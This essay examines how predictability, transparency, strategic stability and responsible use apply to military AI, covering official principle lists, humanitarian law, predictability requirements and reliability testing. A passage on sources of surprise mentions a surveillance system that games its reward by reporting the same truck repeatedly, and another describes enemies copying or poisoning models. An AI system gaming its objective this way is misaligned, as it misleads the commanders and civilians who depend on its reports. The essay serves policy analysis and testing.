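# Predictability, Transparency, Stability and Responsibility as Principles for Governing Military AI

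## What the four principles are and where they come from

Military AI is software that performs tasks in war, or in preparing for war, that once required human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in a video feed, ranking targets or steering a drone that has lost its radio link. Armed forces have used simple forms of it for decades. But most new systems learn from data, and the same kind of software is now used in weapons, headquarters and warning centres. Governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and arms-control scholars have responded with many principles, and four ideas cover most of them. Military AI should be predictable, transparent, stabilising and responsibly used.

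A system is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its behaviour and effects in the conditions in which they will use it. Transparency is the openness of a system, or of the programme behind it, to a specified audience, which may be users, reviewers and investigators, or other states. Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival feels pressed to start or escalate a war it does not want. Responsible use means use under lawful orders, with named people answerable for the system's design, approval and effects. Predictability therefore describes a machine in its setting, stability describes relations between states, and responsibility belongs to people. This difference explains much of why official lists include some of these terms and not others.

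### Three uses of military AI

An autonomous weapon (in UN texts, a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS) identifies, selects and engages targets once activated, without a human operator performing those tasks. Such weapons predate the debate about them. Israel's Harpy drone, which has targeted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A newer example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on a target). Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly use onboard AI to choose and attack targets while out of radio contact.

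Whether a weapon belongs in this class often depends on how soldiers use it. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. A change of orders could move the drone from one legal and ethical category to another without any change to its hardware.

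Decision-support systems give commanders warnings, targets or plans but formally leave the decision to them. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Learned models then pick out vehicles, buildings or hostile actors, and an analyst can ask questions about the result in plain English. Commanders may have less control in practice than they do formally, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Time pressure can also limit checking. A staff officer with ten minutes to review forty recommended targets has fifteen seconds for each.

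Early warning and nuclear command comprise the sensors and software that leaders use to determine whether a missile attack is under way, and the chain through which they would order a response. Few details are public, but according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon is seeking AI tools that would track space and missile threats by combining several sources, including classified intelligence reports. This is technically decision support too, but it deserves separate treatment because an intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and a nuclear war could start if leaders believed a false alarm.

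Wood and colleagues argue that debates should drop the word "AI" wherever possible, since a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The meaning of each principle also depends on the type of system. For an autonomous weapon, predictability means knowing what it will hit and where. For a targeting aid, it means knowing when the recommendations go wrong, and for early warning it is largely about false alarms and missed attacks.

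### Hand-written rules and learned patterns

The decision-support systems of the 1970s used decision trees that experts wrote by hand, with rules such as "if this reading exceeds that threshold, raise this alert." An engineer can read such rules and work out what the machine will do in a given case. The developers of a learned system collect examples of, say, tanks instead of writing rules for recognizing them, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, often millions or billions, until the outputs fit the examples. MetaConstellation contains both kinds of system. An alert that a user sets for, say, ten vehicles crossing a line is a hand-written rule, but the part that decides what counts as a vehicle is learned, and most of the uncertainty comes from that part.

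It is hard to see how a large neural network reached its output, a difficulty engineers call the black-box problem. One remedy is to fit a simpler, readable model to the network's outputs, but Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that the simple model only approximates what happens inside. The problem is worst under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. Marijan's example is a reconnaissance system that has performed well in Ukraine and is then used in a desert. Its record is evidence of how well it works in Ukraine, but conditions in the desert are different.

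War adds two complications. First, an enemy has every reason to push the fighting into conditions that the training data did not cover, so distribution shift, which is mostly accidental in civilian life, becomes something an opponent tries to cause. Second, systems interact. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of studies by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) warn of feedback loops within a system and between autonomous systems, which they think are more likely where machine learning is involved. They add that testing cannot necessarily cover every problem a complex system may meet in a complex environment. Hand-written software can also fail unexpectedly, especially when thousands of rules interact, but an investigator can usually find the faulty rule afterwards.

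### What arms control and the law of war contribute

The concern with stability comes from the nuclear age. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share some interests even while they prepare to fight each other. In their view, arms control aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. A measure can serve these aims without reducing arsenals if it removes a reason to shoot first.

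The four principles serve those aims in different ways. Stability makes war less likely and also lowers its cost in peacetime, because a state that does not fear being overtaken can buy fewer weapons. Transparency towards other states has the same two benefits, since a government that cannot tell what a rival's drones can do will tend to plan for the worst case and spend accordingly. Predictability makes war less likely by reducing the chance that a machine does something its owner never intended and a rival takes for an attack. It also limits destruction once fighting has begun. Responsible use, and the kind of transparency that lets reviewers and investigators find errors, mainly make war less destructive.

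Responsibility has an older root in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

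Proportionality in particular depends on prediction. A commander cannot assess it without knowing roughly what a weapon will strike and when, so predictability is partly a legal requirement as well as a desirable engineering property. The ICRC has warned that the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians, Anews reported from Geneva in November 2026.

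States argue over this mainly in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the convention discusses autonomous weapons, and its current mandate runs through 2028. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its 2019 guiding principles include the statement that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as Spazian and colleagues record. Few governments dispute that statement, but it doesn't specify which human is accountable, or for what.

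### The official lists

The US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, spent 15 months developing them. According to the department's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, they apply to both combat and non-combat uses. NATO followed in 2021 with six principles of responsible use, noting that some allies already had their own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, contains a newer American list.

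| | Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable |
| Nearest to "predictable" | Reliable | Reliability | Reliable, robust |
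| Nearest to "transparent" | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | None |
| Nearest to "responsible" | Responsible | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability | A separate clause on accountability, chiefly for civil liberties |
| Nearest to "stable" | None | None | None |
| Standing in December 2026 | Never openly withdrawn, but in doubt | In force | In force |

It is easier to show that NATO's list is still in use. The alliance made carrying out the principles a priority when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024 (NATO, 2024), and the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture-capital fund, appended them to its investment policy in July 2026 (NIF, 2026). Neither document shows what any allied army does with the principles.

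The American position is less clear. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, required AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that never mentions those principles (Department of War, 2026). In its passage on "responsible AI", he tells the department to avoid models with ideological tuning and models whose suppliers set usage limits that might rule out lawful military uses. He also orders existing AI guidance to be brought into line. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) observed that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded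 the earlier preference for human control.

In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Until it does, the 2020 principles depend on a cross-reference in a document awaiting revision, and programme offices may no longer follow them.

None of the three lists contains "predictable". They use "reliable" instead, probably because reliability is easier to test, since testers can run the system many times and count the failures. Spazian and colleagues say that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable. But two equally reliable systems can differ greatly in predictability. Suppose two target-recognition systems each fail 10 times in 1,000 missions. One system's failures all fall within 50 missions flown in fog, while the other fails at random. A commander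 who knows about the fog can cancel those 50 missions and expect almost no failures. Cancelling 50 missions with the other system prevents, on average, half a failure. The American definition of "reliable" partly addresses this difference by requiring explicit, well-defined uses and testing within them, but it gives no assurance about a system that operates outside those uses. The "governable" principle covers that case by requiring that operators be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

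"Transparent" has split into two ideas. Explainability is the ability to give a person usable reasons for an output, and traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, versions and steps that led to it. A force can have either without the other. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who said he was "satisfied with traceability, not explainability" in an AI system he used. NATO asks for both. The American "traceable" principle also calls for relevant personnel to understand the technology. In each case, the openness is meant for people inside the institution. Marijan calls this internal transparency and finds the same emphasis in the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The lists do not promise disclosure to other governments, which is what arms controllers usually mean by transparency.

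"Stable" is missing for a better reason. A laboratory can measure how often a drone misidentifies a truck, but no test of the drone alone will show whether owning it makes a neighbour more inclined to attack, because that depends on what the neighbour has, believes and fears. Procurement offices cannot certify this, so a list written for them omits it, and someone else in government has to assess it.

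### Why the principles can conflict

Transparency can make a system less predictable. Marijan points out that too much detail about how a system functions may show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with its operation. If a state published its test results in full, its system could behave less predictably in battle than it did in the tests. Marijan also reports the philosopher Nathan Wood's fear that soldiers will assume an explainable system is safe and check it less. Wood would rather soldiers knew when the system works and when it does not. Marijan accepts much of this but answers that investigators still need some explanation after a suspected war crime, to establish whether the machine malfunctioned or a person chose badly.

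Pressure to deploy AI quickly makes both predictability and responsibility harder to maintain. Hegseth's strategy calls for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Testers' and operators' knowledge of a system applies to a particular version, and part of it goes out of date with each replacement. The same pressure affects commanders. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that this requires unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

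The hardest conflict arises when a better system makes relations between rival states less stable. A state might rely for its nuclear deterrent on twenty mobile missile launchers, while a rival has an AI system for finding them. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, ten survive on average and can retaliate. At 95 per cent, one survives. The better system is more reliable, its owner may understand it thoroughly, and lawful commanders may keep it under tight control. It would meet every item on the American and NATO lists, but it would also give the state with the launchers a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

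## Deciding how predictable a system must be

A requirement that a weapon "shall be predictable" is too vague to test. The procurement officer who writes it still has to decide who must be able to predict the weapon's behavior, what they must be able to predict about it, and under what conditions. An anti-vehicle landmine, for example, has a very predictable mechanism, since it explodes when something heavy enough rolls over it. But the soldier who buries it does not know when that will happen, or whether the vehicle will be a tank or a school bus.

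### Outputs, attacks and effects

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it keeps performing as it did in testing, even on data somewhat unlike its training data. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a given deployment. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may never malfunction, but the people who launch it don't know what is in the tunnels, so they can't know which way it will turn. He thinks every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability. Militaries often buy such systems for the same conditions that make them unpredictable, since a force that already had a map of the tunnels would not need the drone.

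Autonomous weapons have the same problem because, as the ICRC pointed out in 2019, their surroundings trigger them at a time and place the user does not know when switching them on. Better recognition software makes such a weapon technically more predictable, but the user still does not know when or where it will be triggered.

A requirement should also distinguish between predicting an attack and predicting its effects. A commander may not know which of a dozen tanks in a valley a munition will hit, or when, and still be confident that it will hit a tank with no civilians nearby. A commander can also know that a strike will hit a particular warehouse at noon but be unable to predict the effects, because nobody knows what the warehouse contains. Distinction and proportionality concern harm to people and objects, so a commander most needs to predict the effects. The machine's outputs and the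 timing and place of the attack matter because they determine those effects.

A system can surprise people even when it behaves correctly. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the "predictability problem" to include right outcomes as well as wrong ones, because the issue is whether people could foresee them at the time of deployment. A munition might correctly identify an enemy fuel lorry but unexpectedly strike it in the middle of a crowded bridge. A tester counting recognition errors would record a success, and a requirement that specifies only an error rate would also miss the problem.

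### Who has to do the predicting

The engineers who built a system can usually predict it better than anyone else, but they are rarely present when a commander decides to use it. The campaign group Article 36 therefore says the user must be able to predict the system. Under the test in its paper *Predictability & understanding technology* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), users must be able to describe, before they launch a weapon, the external conditions that will make it apply force. This means knowing the weapon's target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings it treats as a target, and which unintended objects also fit that profile. Users do not need to read the code, just as people on a video call do not need to understand the software.

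The group thinks two designs fail this test. One is a weapon that changes its target profile after activation, since no user could have described the new profile in advance. The other is a weapon with a learned profile that nobody can put into words. Richard Moyes argues that if developers have trained a system on pictures of tanks without finding out which features it relies on, its user can only say that it attacks things that look like tanks.

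The argument against changing profiles is hard to answer, but the one against learned profiles seems too strong, at least for familiar conditions. Soldiers can't fully explain how they recognise a tank either, and a commander with good error figures for a particular valley and season can plan with them. Once conditions change, the figures are a poor guide, and it helps to know which features the weapon uses. A commander who knows that a munition relies on engine heat can foresee that it may mistake a queue of idling lorries for targets, even if nobody tested it on one. A requirement could accept either error figures or knowledge of the features, provided that a force with only error figures keeps the weapon to the conditions in which testers measured them.

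Learning in the field also makes a system harder to predict. A soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can fire any other, but the Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* argues that machine learning will make autonomous weapons less interchangeable. Two drones of the same model may come to behave differently if they keep learning on different fronts. A force can avoid most of this by freezing the software at delivery, so that every copy of a version behaves alike, but then no drone can adapt to the enemy's new camouflage until the next update.

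### Where the surprises come from

Distribution shift is only one technical cause of unpredictable behaviour. Another, according to UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023), is a faulty specification, where the designers' instructions do not capture what they wanted. For example, a surveillance system rewarded for each military truck it detects may learn to circle a small area and report the same truck repeatedly. A system can also mistake a coincidence for a reliable pattern. A ground vehicle that keeps finding trees near warehouses may start to use trees as a sign of warehouses. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) adds biased or poor-quality data as another cause.

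Engineers catch many of these failures in training, but some appear only when several circumstances coincide. Ten features of a scene, such as light, dust and road surface, with five possible values each, give almost ten million combinations. Holland Michel (2021) concludes in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in some ways that no one can anticipate.

A requirement cannot sensibly rule out all surprises, but it can name the conditions in which the prediction must hold, including terrain, weather, civilian traffic, jamming and likely decoys, and state what the system must do outside them. The second part is difficult because the system must first recognize that conditions have changed, and a system that is misreading its surroundings may not detect the error. Conditions that a clock, a position fix or a human observer can check are therefore more useful than conditions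 the learned software has to judge.

### Should unpredictable weapons be illegal?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The legal basis is Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. A commander who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects cannot limit them, so on this argument a ban would mostly state explicitly what the law already implies.

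The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a draft with a similar rule, which would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited as required by IHL". The draft would also require the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, though states dispute the word "adequately". The ICRC would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a munition finds it, whereas a tank remains a military object.

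The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also finds that some common ethical objections fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but concludes that their unpredictability makes them problematic for now. According to Nathan Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argued in 2022 that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable and so could not count as discriminate. Wood replies that their conclusion depends on a narrow definition, centred on weapons that learn or otherwise become unpredictable to their users. His own broader definition includes radar-homing missiles, many of which their users understand very well. But Blanchard and Taddeo's published definition makes a weapon's ability to rewrite its own rules optional. It may therefore include some fairly simple machines, which are difficult to describe as inherently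 unpredictable.

Wood's broader reply is that the law of distinction mainly governs attacks. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner, but nobody concludes from this that all bombs are illegal. For him, the test is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and a less predictable system can lawfully be used for fewer missions.

Wood illustrates this with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and the office building next door holds a few dozen more. He supposes the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Both attacks would be proportionate, but the attacker must also take feasible precautions to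 reduce civilian harm. Wood therefore concludes that the law would normally require the drone.

The conclusion depends on what the commander knows about the drone. Wood's drone is inaccurate in a predictable way, and he assumes that it stays where its user sends it. If the commander could not be sure that it would keep out of the office building, the bomb might be safer. The example is a good argument against demanding perfect recognition, but it does not support using a machine whose errors are unknown.

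It also relies on a contested reading of the law. A critic could say that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood answers that only people can carry out an attack in the legal sense, and that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases. If courts disagreed, the expected misidentifications could count as attacks on civilians, which no military advantage would excuse.

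The ICRC and Wood would both forbid any attack whose effects the commander cannot anticipate and limit, but they disagree about whether to exclude whole classes of target in advance. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, including against the wounded and those surrendering. Wood thinks machines can already recognise uniforms and raised hands, and that a ban would rule out some attacks that are less harmful than the alternatives. He is probably right about some attacks. But his approach, unlike a ban on a class of targets, relies on commanders, who are often tired and short of time, to judge correctly how well they know their machines.

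### Limits on area, time and target type

Commanders can make an attack more predictable without changing the software. In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly engaging each civilian vehicle it meets, and an area of 10 square kilometres contains 20 such vehicles. The chance that it wrongly engages none of them is 0.995^20, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 9.5 per cent. If the commander confines the munition to 2 square kilometres with 4 civilian vehicles, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

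Time matters because more vehicles enter the area while the munition circles. If ten more enter the larger area every hour and the munition circles for six hours, it meets 80 in total, counting those already there. Narrowing the target type lowers the error rate per vehicle. Suppose the munition may attack only vehicles that also give off a military radar signal, and that this cuts the chance of error to 0.05 per cent per civilian vehicle.

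| Limits on the munition | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of error for each | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km, one pass | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 sq km, one pass | 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 sq km, six hours | 80 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 10 sq km, one pass, radar-emitting vehicles only | 20 | 0.05% | 1.0% |

A requirement based on these figures could read: "On a single pass in dry daylight, over an area of at most 2 square kilometres with at most four civilian vehicles, the commander must be able to state in advance what will trigger an attack, and the chance of a wrongful attack must be at most 2 per cent." This is specific enough for a tester to determine whether a supplier has met it.

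However, if the target could be anywhere in the 10 square kilometres, a munition confined to 2 square kilometres has only a one-in-five chance of being in the right place. Sending five munitions, one to each part, would cover the whole area but bring the risk back to 9.5 per cent. The limit helps when the commander has some reason to expect the target in a particular part, or when someone checks each part for civilians before the next launch. Much of the extra predictability comes from this knowledge of the area.

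The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a drone has enough ammunition for many attacks. On one mission in 200, a kind of dust makes every civilian vehicle look military, and the drone attacks all 20. Otherwise it makes no mistakes. Its average error rate is still 0.5 per cent per vehicle, and it still makes an average of one wrongful attack per ten missions. But the chance of any wrongful attack on a given mission is only 0.5 per cent, so the drone would seem much safer under a requirement that capped this chance alone. A second cap, on the number of attacks a machine may make before a person checks the results, would limit the wrongful attacks on such a mission.

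Limits can also fail. UNIDIR imagines a surveillance drone near a tense border whose camera-based navigation breaks down over mountains, lakes and settlements. The drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace, and that country may take this for an attack. A software boundary does not work if the drone cannot determine its position, so the navigation system needs a predictability requirement too.

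### What raises or lowers the level

According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, Holland Michel's 2020 study recommended researching which factors determine the right level of predictability and developing standard metrics for grading it. Later work has made more progress on the factors than on the metrics.

How predictable a system must be depends first on the stakes. Taddeo and colleagues hold that the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the lower the acceptable risk. They suggest adapting a rule from British safety regulation, under which an operator must keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A tool that proposes delivery routes for rations can be fairly erratic if a clerk reviews its plans. A system that warns of nuclear attack must be far more predictable, because even one false alarm in 100,000 hours would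 mean one about every eleven years.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, break risk down further into four factors: the hazard, which grows with a weapon's payload, range and time in the air; the people and things exposed to it; how vulnerable those are; and the available responses, such as remote shutdown or a time limit. They doubt that states could enforce a simple ban on unpredictable weapons, because predictability is a matter of degree. A very unpredictable component may be acceptable if its errors do almost no harm.

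Their sample risk matrix shows why metrics are difficult. It combines five grades of harm with five bands of likelihood, and the lowest band runs from zero to 20 per cent. The 9.5 per cent and 2 per cent risks in the munition example would therefore both be rated "low", even for the gravest harm. Few people would call a one-in-ten chance of destroying a family's car, perhaps with the family in it, a low risk. The matrix is only meant as a starting point, but one for weapons would need much narrower bands for the lowest likelihoods.

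Their adjustment for weak evidence is more useful. If analysts rate an error as unlikely but have little data behind the estimate, they can move it up to the next likelihood band. For the gravest harm, this raises the risk rating from "low" to "high". So an unfamiliar weapon has to meet a stricter standard than a well-understood one with the same estimated error rate, which is about what a careful commander would want.

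Wood would add the importance of the mission and the harm that alternative weapons would do. Comparing the alternatives is sensible, and the law on precautions already requires it. Considering the mission's importance is riskier, because it relaxes the standard when commanders are under the most pressure to believe their system will work.

### Whether the enemy benefits

Military planners can object that an enemy can exploit whatever is predictable. If a drone always patrols the same road at dawn, an enemy can wait for it there. Learned systems give an enemy more ways to do this. UNIDIR's 2023 study describes attackers who feed a model many inputs, record its outputs and use them to build a close copy. In war, an enemy could set out different decoys and note which ones draw fire. A campaign page, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, alleges that designers respond by deliberately making such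 weapons unpredictable, to stay ahead of enemy systems. If militaries had to do this to win, effectiveness would conflict directly with the law.

A system can usually be predictable to its commander without being predictable to an enemy, because the commander needs to know its effects, while the enemy benefits from knowing its route, timing and weaknesses. Suppose a patrol drone picks one of eight routes at random each night, and its planners have kept all eight away from the border and the hospital. The commander doesn't know which route it will take but has already accepted every one of them. An enemy with one gun beside one route has a one-in-eight chance of meeting the drone that night. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and its user can publish the odds without losing the benefit.

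Randomness would be dangerous in target selection. A munition that classified unclear shapes as tanks partly at random would be harder to fool with decoys, but its commander could no longer say what it was likely to hit. Designers can therefore randomise routes and timing within approved limits, but should keep the target profile fixed.

This answer is weaker against an enemy who has captured a drone or copied its software, because that enemy can experiment for months and may end up predicting the system's mistakes better than its owner does. The owner can look for the same mistakes first and change the software often, but frequent changes leave its commanders knowing the system somewhat less well. Some exploitation is unavoidable for a force that obeys the law. If an enemy learns that a force's drones never strike near hospitals, it may park its launchers beside one, as it might against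 human pilots with the same orders.

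## Testing whether a system is predictable enough

The sample requirement for a loitering munition capped the chance of a wrongful attack at 2 per cent, in daylight and with at most four civilian vehicles in the area. To check whether a munition meets it, a test team has to recreate those conditions, agree on what counts as a failure, and run enough trials that a run without failures would be good evidence that the munition meets the cap. The team must then find out what happens when an enemy tries to fool the sensors. After delivery, it has to monitor how and where soldiers use the munition, and repeat much of the work whenever the supplier changes the software.

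### Official guidance in late 2026

US forces use two kinds of testing. Developmental testing is meant to find faults early, while engineers are still building the system. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions and an independent agency judges whether it does the job. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has governed operational testing of AI since 9 December 2024. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on developmental testing, and the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion volume on autonomous systems that September.

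The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions succeed. The department intends to update it when test methods mature. But the department's guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning, so some of the systems that most need operational testing have no official procedure for that testing.

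Both documents appeared to be in force in early December 2026, although the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, had reported that the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a board set up by the January 2026 AI strategy can still waive any testing requirement not fixed by statute. The office that oversees operational testing lost about half its staff in May 2025 and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the GAO found that some of the remaining staff now oversee programmes in fields they do not know well. Anyone judging an American system should therefore ask whether its programme received a waiver and who checked the tests.

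The British equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, which covers all defence projects that include AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but no newer version seems to be public. Its cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The lawyer Tom Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that a handbook for practitioners has since supplied some of them, including templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and known weaknesses.

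NATO is further behind. In February 2023 its review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board was still developing it in November 2024, and NATO does not seem to have published it since. NATO also has an innovation badge, which shows that a trusted body has tested a product for specific uses. A senior official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* described it as a level of assurance and "not a certification". For now, allies mostly depend on one another's national tests.

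### Conditions and measures

A test programme starts with a written description of the conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain. The Ministry of Defence requires this description to include the mix of cases in the training and test data, and recommends that independent testers collect cases from inside, on and beyond the domain's boundary. For the munition, testers would include some flights over four civilian vehicles, some over five, and some at dusk. Flights beyond the boundary can't count towards the 2 per cent, but they show whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply as the light fades.

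Testers need to choose their measures carefully because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose a recognition system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks. It finds all 10 but also labels 10 of the other 990 as tanks. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, yet half of the vehicles it calls tanks are something else. Testers therefore report precision, the share of alarms that are correct (here 50 per cent), separately from recall, the share of real targets found (here 100 per cent). A commander worried about civilians cares mostly about precision, whereas the crew of an air-defence battery might care more about recall.

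A badly chosen measure can also make the system itself worse. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons detector whose supplier is paid for catching a high share of attacks. Training then penalizes missed attacks heavily, and false alarms rise until troops can no longer use the device. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is too high if the detector samples the air every minute, because 1,440 samples a day would produce between one and two false alarms, and soldiers would soon stop putting on their gas masks in response.

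The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations. The best-known public figures for a US targeting aid come from the 18th Airborne Corps's evaluations of the Maven system. As of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to War on the Rocks. A commander cannot tell from these figures whether Maven's errors were missed tanks or misidentified buses, or whether analysts working with Maven did better than either alone. The figures are also more than two years old, and no newer ones are public.

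Accuracy and precision do not measure predictability. The Department of Defense manual comes closer by directing testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it operates outside its expected limits. Testers could do this simply by showing operators fifty scenes, having them write down what the munition will do in each, and then running it. If the munition acts correctly in 48 scenes but the operators predicted its action in only 30, it is reliable but not very predictable.

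### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers want to show that a system succeeds in at least a fraction R of trials, and they see no failures in n trials. If its true success rate were exactly R, and each trial were independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For a worse system the chance would be smaller. The testers want this chance to be at most 1 − C, where C is their chosen level of confidence:

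Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient number of trials is therefore

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

At 95 per cent confidence, a system that falls short of the requirement would pass by luck at most one time in twenty.

| Required reliability | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
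|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 8 days |
| 99% | 299 | 15 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 4 years |

Testing the munition against its 2 per cent limit takes 149 clean flights, which is feasible, but 29,956 would hardly be. Testers would have to watch a nuclear warning system for about 34 years without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that it raises no more than one in 100,000 hours.

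Good systems can also fail this test. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has one-tenth of the failure rate that a 99 per cent requirement allows, but it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure and running 473 trials instead. They must decide this beforehand, because a team that extends the test after each failure until the results look acceptable can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

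The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they are a random sample of the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. The first assumption is hard to meet even in peacetime testing. If a team makes 299 flights over ten days, and whether the munition works depends entirely on that day's haze, the team has in effect run only ten trials, which support a reliability of only about 74 per cent.

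Neither assumption holds in war. The enemy chooses the conditions and has no reason to choose typical ones. Failures also come in groups, because a decoy that fools one drone will fool every drone with the same software, and an enemy who finds such a decoy will build hundreds. Testers will also fail to think of some conditions. US Patriot missile batteries had a long record of testing when they shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

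### Simulation

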